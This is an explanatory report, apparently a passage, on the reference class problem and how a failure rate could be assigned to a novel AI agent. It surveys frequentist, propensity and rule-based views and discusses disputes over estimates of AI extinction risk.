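# Can a single new system be given a failure rate? The reference class problem

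## What a failure rate for one system could mean

A failure rate is a frequency, the number of times something failed divided by the number of times it could have failed. Airlines, insurers and makers of medical devices rely on failure rates calculated from many similar cases. A new kind of system has no similar cases, or none that everyone would accept as similar, but the people who must decide whether to fly, license or sell it still ask for a failure rate.

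A reference class is the set of cases in which somebody counts how often something happens and then applies that frequency to a single case. Any single case belongs to many reference classes with different failure frequencies, so its probability of failure depends on which class somebody picks. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and they were arguing about it in connection with life insurance well before computers existed.

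The rest of this report uses an invented example. A developer has built an AI agent, which is a language model with software that lets it browse the web, open files and carry out multi-step tasks. Nobody has built anything much like it before. It has completed 1,000 test tasks without a failure, and customers will use it a million times. What is its failure rate? Zero out of 1,000 is a valid frequency, but nobody would promise customers a million uses without a fault on that basis.

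### Three questions in one phrase

Part of the trouble is that "its failure rate" can stand for three different questions.

One possible meaning is how often this agent fails per use. It has completed 1,000 test tasks without a failure, and customers will give it a million more. We can estimate its failure rate from the tests if they resemble the real tasks and the tasks do not affect each other. If the agent fails once in 10,000 tasks, it had about a 90% chance of passing every test, and customers should expect about 100 failures. If it fails once in 1,000, it still had a 37% chance of passing every test, and customers should expect 1,000 failures. That chance drops to 5% only at about 3 failures in 1,000. Statisticians call this rate the 95% upper bound, meaning the highest rate that the results do not rule out at the 5% level. The tests are therefore compatible with anything from no failures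 to about 3,000 in the million customer tasks.

A different question is whether the agent has a particular defect at all, such as deleting the original files whenever a folder's name contains a certain rare string of characters. Either every copy that customers run has this defect or none does. The million uses are therefore a million chances to discover the defect, but only one trial of whether it exists. To get a frequency, one has to count how many other systems had a defect of this kind.

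The last question is whether a one-off event will occur. A rocket, for example, has only one first flight, and the rocket is either lost on that flight or it isn't. For the agent, the event might be an accident so bad that the developer permanently withdraws the agent, which can happen at most once. The probability of such an event is a single-case probability.

### Trials, failures and the pattern of use

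Even the per-use question can't be answered without some definitions. A trial is one occasion on which the system could fail, such as a flight, a request, a task or an hour of use. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) analyses the case of a developer who runs an AI system repeatedly on independent inputs and scores each output 1 if it contains a failure and 0 if it does not. An output can be a single answer or an entire long run with many steps and tool calls. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which deals with several language models working together, likewise counts one complete input to the whole workflow as one trial.

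The choice of unit can change the failure rate considerably. If the invented agent takes 50 steps per task, and one step in 10,000 independently ruins the task, then about one task in 200 fails. Both rates are correct, but a developer selling the agent will probably prefer to quote the rate per step. A rate per use also does not translate directly into a rate per month. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) makes this point about the probability of failure on demand, which safety engineers use for equipment that must work when called upon, such as an emergency shutdown. This is the probability that the system fails on the next demand, drawn at random, so converting it into a rate over time requires knowing how often demands arrive.

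The same paper defines a failure as the system not providing the required service under the specified conditions. So somebody must have specified the service and the conditions, and there must be some way to tell whether the system provided that service. The paper assumes an accurate "oracle", a judge that marks every outcome as a dangerous failure or not. This assumption is reasonable for an emergency valve, but it is a large one for an agent told to tidy up somebody's files, since two reasonable customers may disagree about whether the job went well.

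Then there is the mix of work. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, described the operational profile as "a quantitative characterization of how a system will be used". In practice that means a list of the kinds of input and conditions that the system meets in real use, each with its frequency. *More Agents, More Reliable?* divides the possible demands into groups, chosen so that the demands within a group are exchangeable in difficulty: the assessor judges them alike, and the order of successes and failures among them makes no difference to the probability. For language-model agents, the paper suggests grouping by features that predict difficulty, such as the type of task and the evidence available. If group 1 makes up a share p₁ of all uses and the system fails on a fraction f₁ of them, and so on for the other groups, then

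per-use failure rate = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + … + pₖfₖ

In an invented example, the agent fails on one in 100,000 tasks when it drafts letters and on one in 1,000 when it makes payments. If 90% of the million tasks are letters and the rest are payments, customers will see about 109 failures. If the split is half and half, they will see about 505, even though the agent is the same. The failure rate depends on both the agent and how it is used, so any figure given without a pattern of use is incomplete. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives an example from the railways. A claim that a system detects a person on the tracks with 99.9999% sensitivity refers to an expected environment, and it means that the system will miss at most one person in a million in that environment.

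Statisticians call a reference class a population. A report from the National Academies Press describes the population in software testing as all possible scenarios of use, each represented according to how often it occurs. So for the per-use question, the agent's reference class is its own uses, which can be counted even though the agent has no predecessors.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) starts from the classical definition of reliability, the probability that a system will do its job without failing for a stated time under stated conditions. The paper argues that this definition does not carry over directly to AI agents, because an agent may meet web pages, tools and instructions that its designers never listed. On this account, there is no fixed distribution of demands to average over. An engineer can still stipulate a distribution and report the failure rate under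 it, but the customer then has to ask whether that distribution resembles their own use of the system.

### John Smith, aged fifty

The defect question and the one-off question lack even this much, because the only trials to count are those of other systems, so both questions raise the reference class problem in its original form.

The English logician John Venn described this problem in the nineteenth century using the example of John Smith, a man aged fifty. Suppose that eight out of ten men of that age live eleven years more. That figure alone does not give Smith's chance of doing so, because he also has tuberculosis and comes from a northern climate, and each of these facts puts him in another class with another death rate. An individual thing, Venn wrote, "has not one distinct and appropriate class or group" to which it alone belongs. Learning more about Smith does not help, since it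 only reveals more attributes and therefore more classes.

Venn distinguished a mild form of the difficulty from an aggravated one. In the mild form, each class contains the next, as mammals include men, and the wider classes only give vaguer guidance. In the aggravated form, the classes overlap, but neither contains the other. Venn imagined that nine out of ten Englishmen suffer from living in Madeira, while nine out of ten consumptives benefit from it. Both statistics can be true, but a consumptive Englishman deciding whether to go would draw opposite conclusions from them. Even together, they don't determine how *consumptive Englishmen* fare in Madeira, where nearly all of them might recover or nearly all might die.

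The name came later, from the German philosopher Hans Reichenbach. He wrote in 1949 that an individual thing or event "may be incorporated in many reference classes, from which different ...". Both men were frequentists, who hold that probabilities are frequencies, so they were describing a difficulty in their own theory. Hubert (2020), in *Reviving Frequentism*, counts them among the founders of frequentism.

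The new agent is in John Smith's position because it belongs to several classes: language models, its developer's products, and agents with web access. Suppose (the counts are again invented) that a file-deleting defect was found in 10 of 200 earlier language models, 1 of the developer's 10 earlier products, and 6 of 20 earlier agents with web access. The probability that the new agent has the defect is then 5%, 10% or 30%, depending on which class is used. Both of the smaller classes may lie inside the class of language models, which is Venn's mild form of the problem, but neither lies inside the other, as in the Madeira example. This is the developer's first agent with web access, so combining the two smaller classes leaves no earlier cases from which to calculate a rate.

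The reference class problem still partly applies to the per-use question. The next task is a use of this agent, but it is also a payment, perhaps from a new customer and on a website the agent has never visited, and the agent may fail at a different rate in each of those classes. The developer does at least have trials of the agent itself to sort into classes.

### Is there a right class, and could anyone know it?

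In 2007 the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that the term "reference class problem" covered two different problems. The metaphysical problem is whether there is one correct class, which would make one of the figures 5%, 10% and 30% *the* probability that the agent has the defect. The epistemological problem is how someone who needs a probability to guide reasoning and action could know which class to use.

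Hájek thought that the metaphysical problem dissolves. Probability, on his account, is at bottom a relation between two things, what one asks about and the condition under which one asks, much as a distance is always a distance from somewhere. There is the probability of the defect given that the system is a language model, and there is its probability given that the system has web access. These are different quantities, so they do not contradict each other, and the demand for a probability with no condition attached was a mistake. (He also argued that rival theories of probability have reference class problems of their own, and not only the frequency theory.)

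But he conceded that the epistemological problem remains, which is the one that worries the developer. An insurer who offers to cover the agent against deleted files has to set a single premium. Although all three probabilities are correct relative to their conditions, somebody still has to choose which condition should guide the decision.

The seriousness of the reference class problem depends partly on how many predictions someone has to make. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, separate the individual reference class problem, which stands in the way of estimating a single probability, from the problem that can arise when someone uses statistical tools to make predictions about many individuals at once. A lender with a million applicants is making many predictions, while the developer with one unprecedented agent needs a single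 probability.

### Chance and uncertainty

The word "probability" is also ambiguous. Suppose somebody tosses a coin, catches it and covers it with a hand. Before the toss, one might say, there was a chance of one half that it would land heads, and this was a fact about coins and tosses. Now that the coin has landed, it shows either heads or tails, and the "one half" that people still assign to heads describes only what they do not know.

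The two ideas have long histories. Hubert contrasts Laplace, who reduced probability to incomplete knowledge of the conditions from which a process starts, with Johannes von Kries, who based it on real variation in those conditions. On von Kries's approach, a probability can describe something objective even if every outcome is determined by what came before, as may well be true inside a computer.

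For the agent, the defect question resembles the covered coin. The agent either has the defect or does not, and a probability of 10% measures somebody's information about it. The per-use question looks more like the repeated toss. Two invented cases show how confusing the two questions leads to errors. In the first, the agent fails at random on one task in a million. In the second, there is a 10% probability that the agent has a defect that causes failure on one task in 100,000, and a 90% probability that it never fails. In both cases, the probability of failure on the next task is one in a million, and the expected number of failures in a million tasks is one. But the chance of at least one failure in those million tasks is about 63% in the first case, from the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ for n independent uses at rate p. In the second it is about 10%, and if there are any failures, there will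 probably be around ten. A single figure of "one in a million" hides this difference, which would matter to an insurer.

One could try to avoid the reference class problem by treating every such figure as only a measure of uncertainty. Jonathan Fuller made a similar proposal for medicine, that doctors applying trial results to a patient should read the probabilities as credences, or degrees of belief, about that patient. But a doctor still needs a basis for the credence, and Devanesan (2023) argued in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* that Fuller's proposal misses the real problem, which is to decide which objective considerations should count in the individual case.

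Philosophers and engineers have given four main answers to the question of what the developer can say about the agent. The first is that only classes have frequencies, so a single system has no failure rate of its own. The second is that one of the many classes the system belongs to is the right one, and a rule can pick it out. The third is that the rate is a propensity, meaning a tendency to fail that belongs to the system itself and exists whether or not anybody runs it again. The fourth is that the rate is a degree of belief, which measures how strongly a person expects the system to fail, given the evidence they have.

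## The view that a single system has no failure rate of its own

The mathematician Richard von Mises stated this view most plainly in *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, a lecture he gave in September 1940. He held that probability theory applies to repeated events, such as throws of a die, and to attributes found in a large population, but not to an isolated fact. He refused to apply it to the question of whether Napoleon was a historical person or a solar myth. People call such things probable in everyday speech, but not in the theory's sense, just as they use "energy" without meaning the quantity that physicists measure. By the same rule, a developer could say that a new agent is probably free of a certain defect, but could not give that a probability of 97%.

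Von Mises built his theory on the *Kollektiv*, an endless series of observations in which the share of each result settles towards a fixed value as the series grows. That value is the probability of the result within that series. To get a probability of death, he took a large group of healthy men aged forty and recorded a one for each man who reached forty-one and a zero for each man who died first. If the share of zeros settles at 1%, that figure describes the series, not any man in it. In his 1928 book *Probability, Statistics and Truth*, von Mises wrote that the phrase "probability of death" means nothing when it refers to a single person, even if we know that person's health in detail.

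Narrowing the class does not give an individual his own death rate either, as Venn had found with John Smith. Von Mises argued that the class can always be narrowed further until only the man himself is left, and that any death rate before that point is still the rate of a group.

Another reason to take the refusal seriously is that nobody can check a figure for a single case. Suppose the developer announces a 5% probability that the agent has the file-deleting defect. Engineers would not refute that figure by showing that the defect is absent, or even by finding it, because things with a 5% probability do happen. The same would be true had the developer announced 1% or 50%. A rate over many trials can be checked. If the developer claims one failure per 1,000 tasks and customers report 5,000 failures in a million tasks, those reports are strong evidence against the claim.

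Broad (1937) explained that "probability" in von Mises's theory has meaning only in reference to a collective. On that reading, a sentence such as "this rocket has a 3% probability of failing" is incomplete because the speaker has not named the collective.

### Counting over a class of one

If we ignore von Mises and give a single system a frequency, a system used only once can only have a failure rate of 0 or 1. Suppose a company launches a rocket once and then goes bankrupt. The rocket's flights form a class with one member, so its failure rate is 1 if it exploded and 0 if it reached orbit. An engineer who had called the launch risky but likely to succeed would be wrong either way, because this way of counting makes the loss either certain or impossible.

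Finite frequentism is the theory that a probability is the share of actual cases, in some finite class, in which the thing happened. *“Mises redux” — Redux* (Hájek, 1996) gives fifteen arguments against it, including this problem of the single case.

A second flight would not help much, because the only possible rates would then be 0, one half and 1. A class of n cases allows only rates that are multiples of 1/n, so a coin tossed an odd number of times can never be fair. The agent's 1,000 tests allow a rate of 0 or one in 1,000 but nothing in between, although its developer might hope to have achieved a rate of one in 10,000.

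Hájek also objected that finite frequentism makes the probability of one event depend on what happens to other things far away. In the invented example from earlier, engineers found the file-deleting defect in 10 of 200 language models, or 5%. If a rival company now releases 50 more models and 15 of them have the defect, the count becomes 25 in 250, and the probability for the agent doubles to 10%, even though nobody has changed the agent. One could reasonably treat the rival's results as evidence about the agent, but a finite frequentist has to say that the probability itself has changed.

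Another objection is that this view makes some explanations circular. If a coin lands heads in about half of a long run of tosses, people explain this by saying that the coin is fair. But if "the coin is fair" only means that it landed heads about half the time, this explains the frequency by itself. Similarly, when an engineer says that the agent passed its tests *because* its failure rate is low, this explains the results only if the rate is something more than the results.

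None of this counts against von Mises's view, since he did not assign probabilities to short series. If anything, it supports his view, because anyone who wants a figure strictly between 0 and 1 for a single launch must mean something other than how often that rocket actually failed.

### An endless series that nobody runs

The usual repair is to count launches that never take place. *Fifteen arguments against hypothetical frequentism* (Hájek, 2009) defines hypothetical frequentism as the view that an attribute has probability p in a class if its relative frequency would tend to p in an infinite sequence of members of that class. On this view, the bankrupt company's rocket can have a failure rate of 3%, because 3% of an endless series of such launches would have failed. The rate also no longer has to be a multiple of 1/n.

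Von Mises answered the objection that infinite series do not exist by pointing out that every straight line people meet is finite too, and geometry still assumes infinite ones. That seems fair for dice, where the infinite series idealises a long one that people have observed, much as a geometer extends a drawn segment. But the rocket flew only once, and one launch is like a single point, through which lines run in every direction, so it does not determine which series to assume.

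It is also unclear what the imaginary launches have in common. If each one copies the real launch exactly, including every weld and gust of wind, and the laws of physics are deterministic, then every launch ends the same way and the rate is 0 or 1 again. If the welds and the wind vary, somebody has to specify how much and how often. That amounts to choosing a reference class, so the hypothetical series has the same difficulty as the real ones.

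Even with the class settled, it is hard to say what would make the claim about the endless series true. No law of logic or physics prevents a fair coin from landing heads every time, forever. The share of heads in an endless series can also depend on the order of the results. Suppose the tosses run heads, tails, heads, tails, so that the share of heads tends to one half. The series contains infinitely many heads and infinitely many tails, so the same results can be rearranged as two heads, one tail, two heads, one tail, and the share then tends to two thirds. Imaginary first launches of one rocket, unlike tosses of a real coin, don't come in an order that would settle which share to use.

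Hubert grants that most philosophers now regard frequentism as dead, but he has tried to supply the missing facts from physics. He starts from deterministic laws and all the possible starting states of a system's particles. A behaviour is typical if almost all of those states lead to it, and a probability is a typical long-run frequency. An endless run of heads remains possible, but almost none of the starting states produce it. This is a decent account of what makes the claim about the coin true. Hubert accepts that some ordinary uses of probability don't fit this account and would need another interpretation. The probability that a developer will have to withdraw an AI agent seems to be one of these, since nobody can write down the possible starting states of the agent, its customers and the websites it visits.

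### Three ways to justify a figure

The best-known recent refusal rests on more practical grounds. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Unlike von Mises, they do not object in principle to probabilities for unique events. They argue that a government that uses such an estimate to restrict what people may do owes those people an explanation of it. They see only three ways a forecaster could convince a sceptic, and argue that all three fail for AI extinction risk.

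One way to estimate a probability is by induction from past cases. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the result might vary by 20% or so with the choice of past data, which is good enough for an insurer. Political events are harder to estimate this way. Before 2015, a Greek exit from the eurozone would have been unprecedented, but the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock pointed out that one could group it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. Extinction caused by AI is much less like any past event. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and mass-casualty accidents as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor reject them all because none bears on whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

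A forecaster without past cases might still deduce a probability from a model, as with asteroid impacts. Nobody has recorded an impact that ended a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from the relation between size and frequency. Data from nuclear tests help to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin world agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this works because an asteroid impact is a purely physical process. For AI, some researchers have assumed that a human-level system would need about as much computation as a human brain. That assumption is much less certain than anything in the asteroid model, and even if it were right, it would not give a probability of losing control.

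That leaves the forecaster's own judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with training and skill in forecasting, tried to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. Individual estimates differed even more. An expert at the 75th percentile said 12%, and a superforecaster at the 25th percentile gave at most a hundredth of that.

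Skill at predicting elections may not carry over to something so unlike an election, so forecasters' track records may not settle such a disagreement as they normally would. Narayanan and Kapoor add a mathematical reason why past scores are little help with small probabilities. Suppose two forecasters answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first always gives the true probability. The second does too, except that she says 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. They differ on only one question in a hundred, and then by less than one percentage point. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, which penalises a forecaster according to the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, their scores differ on average by around one ten-thousandth of a point per question, which is much smaller than the chance variation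 in the outcomes. It would take something like a hundred million questions to be 95% sure that the better forecaster comes out ahead, and about a trillion under the Brier score, which uses squared errors.

This last argument seems right, and it applies well beyond extinction. A safety engineer could overestimate the probability of every rare accident by a factor of 1,000 and still have a good overall forecasting record.

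The argument about reference classes is less decisive, because Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the lack of a class is "a matter of degree, not kind". Its force therefore depends on how far a given case is from having one. For the invented agent, the probability of the file-deleting defect was 5%, 10% or 30% depending on the class. This sixfold spread is far worse than the 20% they allow car insurers, but very small compared with the disagreements about extinction. Their essay contains no rule for when to stop giving figures, and a developer could accept all of it and still think that "somewhere between 5% and 30%" is worth reporting.

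A reader commenting on the essay raised a different problem. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably *increase* the risk of extinction, but if that risk is too uncertain to estimate, it is hard to see how they know this. They say in a footnote that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict other people's freedom. That would justify declining to act on a high estimate, but it does not support a claim about whether restrictions would raise or lower the risk.

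### Reference classes for advanced AI

A year earlier, Zach Freitas-Groff had tried what Narayanan and Kapoor consider hopeless in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023). He looked for classes that might include the arrival of superhuman artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people in all areas) and collected a frequency or an estimated risk for each. For impacts over fifty years, five of his classes gave the following figures for extinction or serious defects.

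| Reference class | What Freitas-Groff estimated | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrivals of a newly capable species | Share of other species that die out | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier threatening inventions | Chance of human extinction | 0.61% | 6.33% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2 in 10 billion | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Chance that one kills everybody | 0 | 0.104% | 0.07% |
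| Other alleged extinction threats | Chance of human extinction | 0 | 0.056% | 0.005% |

The species row includes the large animals that died out soon after humans reached their habitats and the island birds that died out after people brought in new mammals. The products include recalled cars and meat, and drugs that their makers withdrew. A sixth class, governments and corporations, was used only to estimate what share of the world's resources a superhuman AI might come to control.

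The row for inventions shows how much a figure can depend on who does the counting. No invention has ever wiped out humanity, so the observed frequency is zero. To get a positive number, Freitas-Groff combined the record with a prior, a set of probabilities held before looking at the record. With the prior he chose, n threatening inventions and no extinctions give a probability of 0.5/(n + 1) for the next one. Someone who counts 10 threatening inventions gets about 4.5%, while someone who counts 100 gets about 0.5%, even if they disagree only about whether, for example, all biological weapons are one invention or many. Freitas-Groff calculated the figure both for categories of invention and for single inventions, and he describes his choice of what counts as threatening as subjective.

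His estimates of the probability of extinction by 2070 ranged from one in 10,000 to one in six, depending on how one combines and interprets the classes. The larger figure is about 1,700 times the smaller. He gave some classes less weight because they seemed less informative, and he acknowledges that the exercise rests on judgement calls.

He anticipated the objection that this is only "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks the class that suits it. He answered that some classes are more plausible than others, that the spread of figures suggests a reasonable range, and that the exercise at least shows which class a person has to rely on to get a high or low number. The last point is a good one, because someone who expects AI to affect humans as humans affected the mammoths will be more worried than someone who classes AI with supernovae, and the two can then discuss which comparison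 fits better instead of just exchanging percentages.

The claim about the range is weaker. A range of frequencies from several classes contains the right answer only if at least one class is close enough to the case, and whether any class is close enough was the original question. The exercise mostly fails as an answer to Narayanan and Kapoor, and illustrates their point about induction well, since a sceptic who asks why a species' arrival should count for more than a supernova gets an appeal to plausibility. But their claim that such comparisons are uninformative about the main uncertainties goes too far. The record of newly capable species is some evidence about what happens to less capable ones, even if nobody can say how strong that evidence is.

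### Where one system supplies many trials

The arguments so far concern things that happen at most once, such as a launch, a catastrophe, or the presence of a defect in a design. The agent's million tasks are different because they form a long series, and von Mises would have assigned a probability within that series.

Besides a settled frequency, von Mises would have required the results to be irregular, meaning that no gambling system could beat them. If somebody selects trials by a rule that uses only a trial's position and the results before it, the frequency among the selected trials must be the same as in the whole series. Suppose the agent fails on every hundredth task because its memory fills up, and then restarts. Its failure frequency is 1%, but somebody who selects every hundredth task finds a frequency of 100%. The 1% is therefore a correct frequency but not a probability in von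 Mises's sense, and a customer who knew the pattern could avoid every failure by restarting the agent after every 99 tasks. Some engineers hold that software never fails at random, but a varied and unpredictable mix of tasks can make the series of failures irregular even if the program is not.

For a series that passes this test, Narayanan and Kapoor's complaints mostly no longer apply. The past cases are earlier runs of the same agent, and a forecaster who says that it will fail on one task in 500 will soon have a track record on that kind of question. Narayanan and Kapoor think it worthwhile to forecast how AI systems will perform on particular tests, because those events are neither unique nor rare.

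Von Mises's theory even partly covers one-off events. In one of his examples, a player wins each game with probability p and loses with probability q. If an endless series of these games is divided into groups of three, the player wins at least two games in a fraction p³ + 3p²q of the groups. The agent's tasks can be grouped the same way, a million at a time. If the agent causes an accident bad enough for withdrawal once in 100 million tasks, at random, then about 1% of the groups contain such an accident. That 1% is a frequency in von Mises's sense, even though this developer will only ever see one group.

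However, the calculation has to start from the figure of one in 100 million. Von Mises stated that probability theory only turns given frequencies into other frequencies, so the first one has to come from observation. But 1,000 tests without a failure cannot distinguish a rate of one in 100 million from a rate of one in 100,000. The step also does not help with the file-deleting defect, because all the agent's tasks together still count as a single trial for that defect.

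## The view that the right class can be chosen by rule

An insurer who agreed with von Mises would still have to set a premium for the new agent, and would probably start by looking up how other agents have done. Several philosophers, and later a law professor, have proposed rules for choosing which records to use.

To compare the rules, suppose the developer has built agents before, unlike in the earlier version of the example, and the new agent has not yet run any tests. The insurer has these records, in which each class is part of the one above it.

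| Class | Failures | Rate | 95% interval | Failures to expect in a million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agents | 2,000 in 50,000 tasks | 4% | 3.8 to 4.2% | 38,000 to 42,000 |
| The developer's agents | 100 in 5,000 tasks | 2% | 1.6 to 2.4% | 16,000 to 24,000 |
| The developer's agents when they had the same tools | 1 in 20 tasks | 5% | 0.1 to 25% | 1,000 to 250,000 |

A 95% interval works like the 95% upper bound but also has a lower end. Further down the table, the earlier cases resemble the new agent more closely, but there are fewer of them, so the insurer's estimate is less precise. Precision improves only with the square root of the number of cases, as Franklin noted in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem* (2010). The records fix the developer's 2% to within 0.4 percentage points. To know a failure rate of 5% that closely, the insurer would need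 more than 11,000 tasks with the same tools instead of 20.

### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

Reichenbach's rule was to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Thorn, in *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, splits this into two principles. If we know that a case belongs to a class, and how often something happens in that class, we have a reason to use that frequency as the probability for the case. We lose that reason if we also know that the case belongs to a narrower class within the first that has a different frequency. In his example, 5% of dogs have fleas, so we give a neighbour's dog, Flint, a 5% probability of having them, until we find a different figure for dachshunds and remember that Flint is a dachshund.

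Under this rule, the insurer uses the developer's 2% instead of the 4% for all agents. Whether the 1 in 20 should then replace the 2% depends on what counts as reliable, which the rule doesn't specify. It probably shouldn't, because an agent that fails on 2% of its tasks has about a one in three chance of failing at least once in 20. One failure in 20 is therefore very weak evidence that the tools make any difference.

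Once the new agent has passed its 1,000 tests, those tests form a narrower class than any in the table, so under Reichenbach's rule we can use them to answer the per-use question. There is no such class for the defect question, because the only class narrower than "earlier systems like this one" contains only the agent itself.

The rule must also exclude artificial classes. Thorn imagines a class of Flint and all the dachshunds that died before the age of twelve. It is narrower than the class of dachshunds, and almost none of its members reach twelve, but nobody should conclude from this that Flint will die young. A rival company could similarly make the new agent look likely to delete files by grouping it with every earlier agent that deleted a customer's files. Later philosophers excluded such classes by allowing only "projectable" properties, roughly those that support a generalisation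 from known cases to unknown ones. Thorn complains that they gave no test for projectability.

When two classes overlap and neither contains the other, as with Venn's Englishmen and consumptives in Madeira, Reichenbach advised making no judgement until someone has collected figures for the overlap. This is sound advice for a scientist, but little help to an insurer who has to set a premium before those figures are available.

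### Dividing only where it matters

Narrowing a class can also waste data. If the insurer counted only agents released on a Tuesday, most of the 50,000 tasks would drop out, and the rest would be no more relevant than before. In 1971 Wesley Salmon proposed the rule of using the broadest homogeneous class, meaning the largest class that includes the case and that no relevant factor divides into parts with different rates.

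Under this rule, the developer matters but the day of release doesn't. The developer's agents failed on 2% of their tasks and all other agents on 4.2%, and with so many tasks that gap is far too large to be chance. The class of all agents is therefore not homogeneous, and the insurer has to use the narrower class of the developer's own agents.

That class may not be homogeneous either. Suppose the 5,000 tasks came from five agents with 1,000 tasks each, and that these agents failed 5, 10, 15, 20 and 50 times. The total is still 100 failures and the usual formula still gives an interval of 1.6 to 2.4%, but only one of the five agents has a rate inside it. The interval describes the average over the tasks that these agents ran, whereas the insurer wants the rate of a sixth agent. For that purpose there are five cases to learn from, not 5,000, and the precision in the table was partly an illusion.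 (Partial pooling, a Bayesian technique, takes account of how much such agents differ from each other.)

Another problem is that no finite amount of data could confirm that a class is homogeneous, because, as Roth and Tolbert point out, Salmon's condition covers every possible way of dividing it. And if a program always gives the same output for the same input, the inputs that make it fail form a class with a failure rate of 100% and the rest form a class with a rate of 0, so only those two classes are homogeneous. The insurer can sensibly use the broadest class that no *known* factor divides, but then the right class changes whenever somebody discovers another factor that divides it. The rule then gives the rate that makes the best use of what the insurer knows, rather than a rate that belongs to the agent.

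### When the classes disagree

In *Objective Probability*, written in the 1980s, Kyburg (2013) dealt with unreliable statistics by replacing exact rates with intervals. He counts two classes as conflicting only if neither interval contains the other, and when they conflict, he uses the narrower class. If one interval lies inside the other, he uses the more precise interval.

These rules settle what Reichenbach left vague. The intervals for all agents and for the developer's agents don't overlap, so the rules select the developer's narrower class. The interval for the same tools, 0.1 to 25%, contains the developer's interval and so doesn't override it, which leaves the insurer with 1.6 to 2.4%. A class of one gives an interval of 0 to 100%, which contains every other interval and so never overrides any of them. *Computing Reference Classes* (Loui, 2013) describes an early attempt to program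 these rules, using a baseball team as an illustration. If nothing is known about the team's home games with a particular pitcher and batter, the rules use the figure for all its home games.

The same mechanism can make the answer change sharply after a single additional failure. If two of the 20 tasks had failed, the narrow interval would have been about 1.2 to 32%, and the insurer's answer would not have changed. With three failures, the interval would have been about 3.2 to 38%, which no longer contains 1.6 to 2.4%, so the insurer would have had to quote 3.2 to 38%.

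Thorn described a case in which Kyburg's rule gives too high a probability. A company makes urns, and 51% of all the balls in them are red. One ball comes from an urn of 100 balls, of which exactly 49 are known to be white. At most 51 can be red, and fewer if the urn contains a third colour, so the probability that the ball is red should be below 51%. Kyburg's rule still gives 51%, because the interval for this urn, 0 to 51%, contains the figure for all urns. Thorn proposed that a narrower class should override a broader one whenever we know more about it than we would about an arbitrary group of the same size from the broader class.

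For two overlapping classes that disagree, Kyburg's rule uses neither and looks for another class. Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem*, argues that we can often do better by combining them. Take one member from each class, keep only the pairs in which both members have the feature or both lack it, and count how many of those pairs have it. If the rates in the two classes are r and s, the answer is

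combined probability = rs / (rs + (1 − r)(1 − s))

He applies the formula to Robert, who lives on the south side of the third floor of a building. Of the residents on the third floor, 40% own a car, and of those on the south side, 60% do. The formula gives a 50% chance that Robert owns a car, which seems fair.

The formula gives a much odder result for the file-deleting defect. It combines the earlier figures of 10% for the developer's products and 30% for agents with web access into 4.5%, which is lower than either, because it treats 50% as neutral and any lower rate as evidence against the defect. But both rates are higher than the 5% for language models in general, so an engineer would more naturally treat both as signs of higher risk. If the two features occur independently of each other among models with the defect, and also among models without it, the probability is 47.5%.

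In his earlier paper, Thorn thought it reasonable in such cases to conclude only that the probability lies between the two rates, which here means between 10% and 30%. Both calculations give results outside that range. Franklin calls the problem of conflicting classes "unsolved", and that still seems right. Any formula for combining the rates has to assume something about how the features interact, and nobody has the data on the overlap between the classes that would show whether the assumption is true.

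### Choosing a class as statisticians choose a model

Courts have to decide cases even though philosophers disagree about how to choose a reference class. Charles Shonubi, a toll collector, was caught at a New York airport with 103 balloons of heroin in his digestive tract, and the judge had to estimate how much he had smuggled over eight trips in total. As Chang, Diana and Tolbert recount in *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024), a government statistician used the record of Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport during the same period. The statistician could instead have used smugglers caught anywhere, or toll collectors.

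Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, argues that common sense can reject a class like toll collectors, but that good lawyers never propose such a class and instead propose plausible ones that suit their clients. He therefore suggests treating each class as a statistical model. A more complicated curve can always fit a set of points better, but past a certain complexity it follows random variation in the data and predicts new points worse. A class that is too narrow has the same fault, while one that is too broad ignores real differences.

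Statisticians have formulas for striking this balance, and Franklin reports that Cheng recommended the Akaike information criterion or something like it. This criterion selects the model with the lowest score, which is twice the number of quantities to be estimated minus twice the logarithm of the probability of the data under the fitted model. In the insurer's records, giving the developer's agents their own failure rate improves the fit by 69 points and adds a 2-point penalty for the extra rate, so the score falls by 67. Giving the 20 tasks with the same tools their own rate improves the fit by only 0.7 points for the same penalty, so the score rises by 1.3 and the insurer should use 2%.

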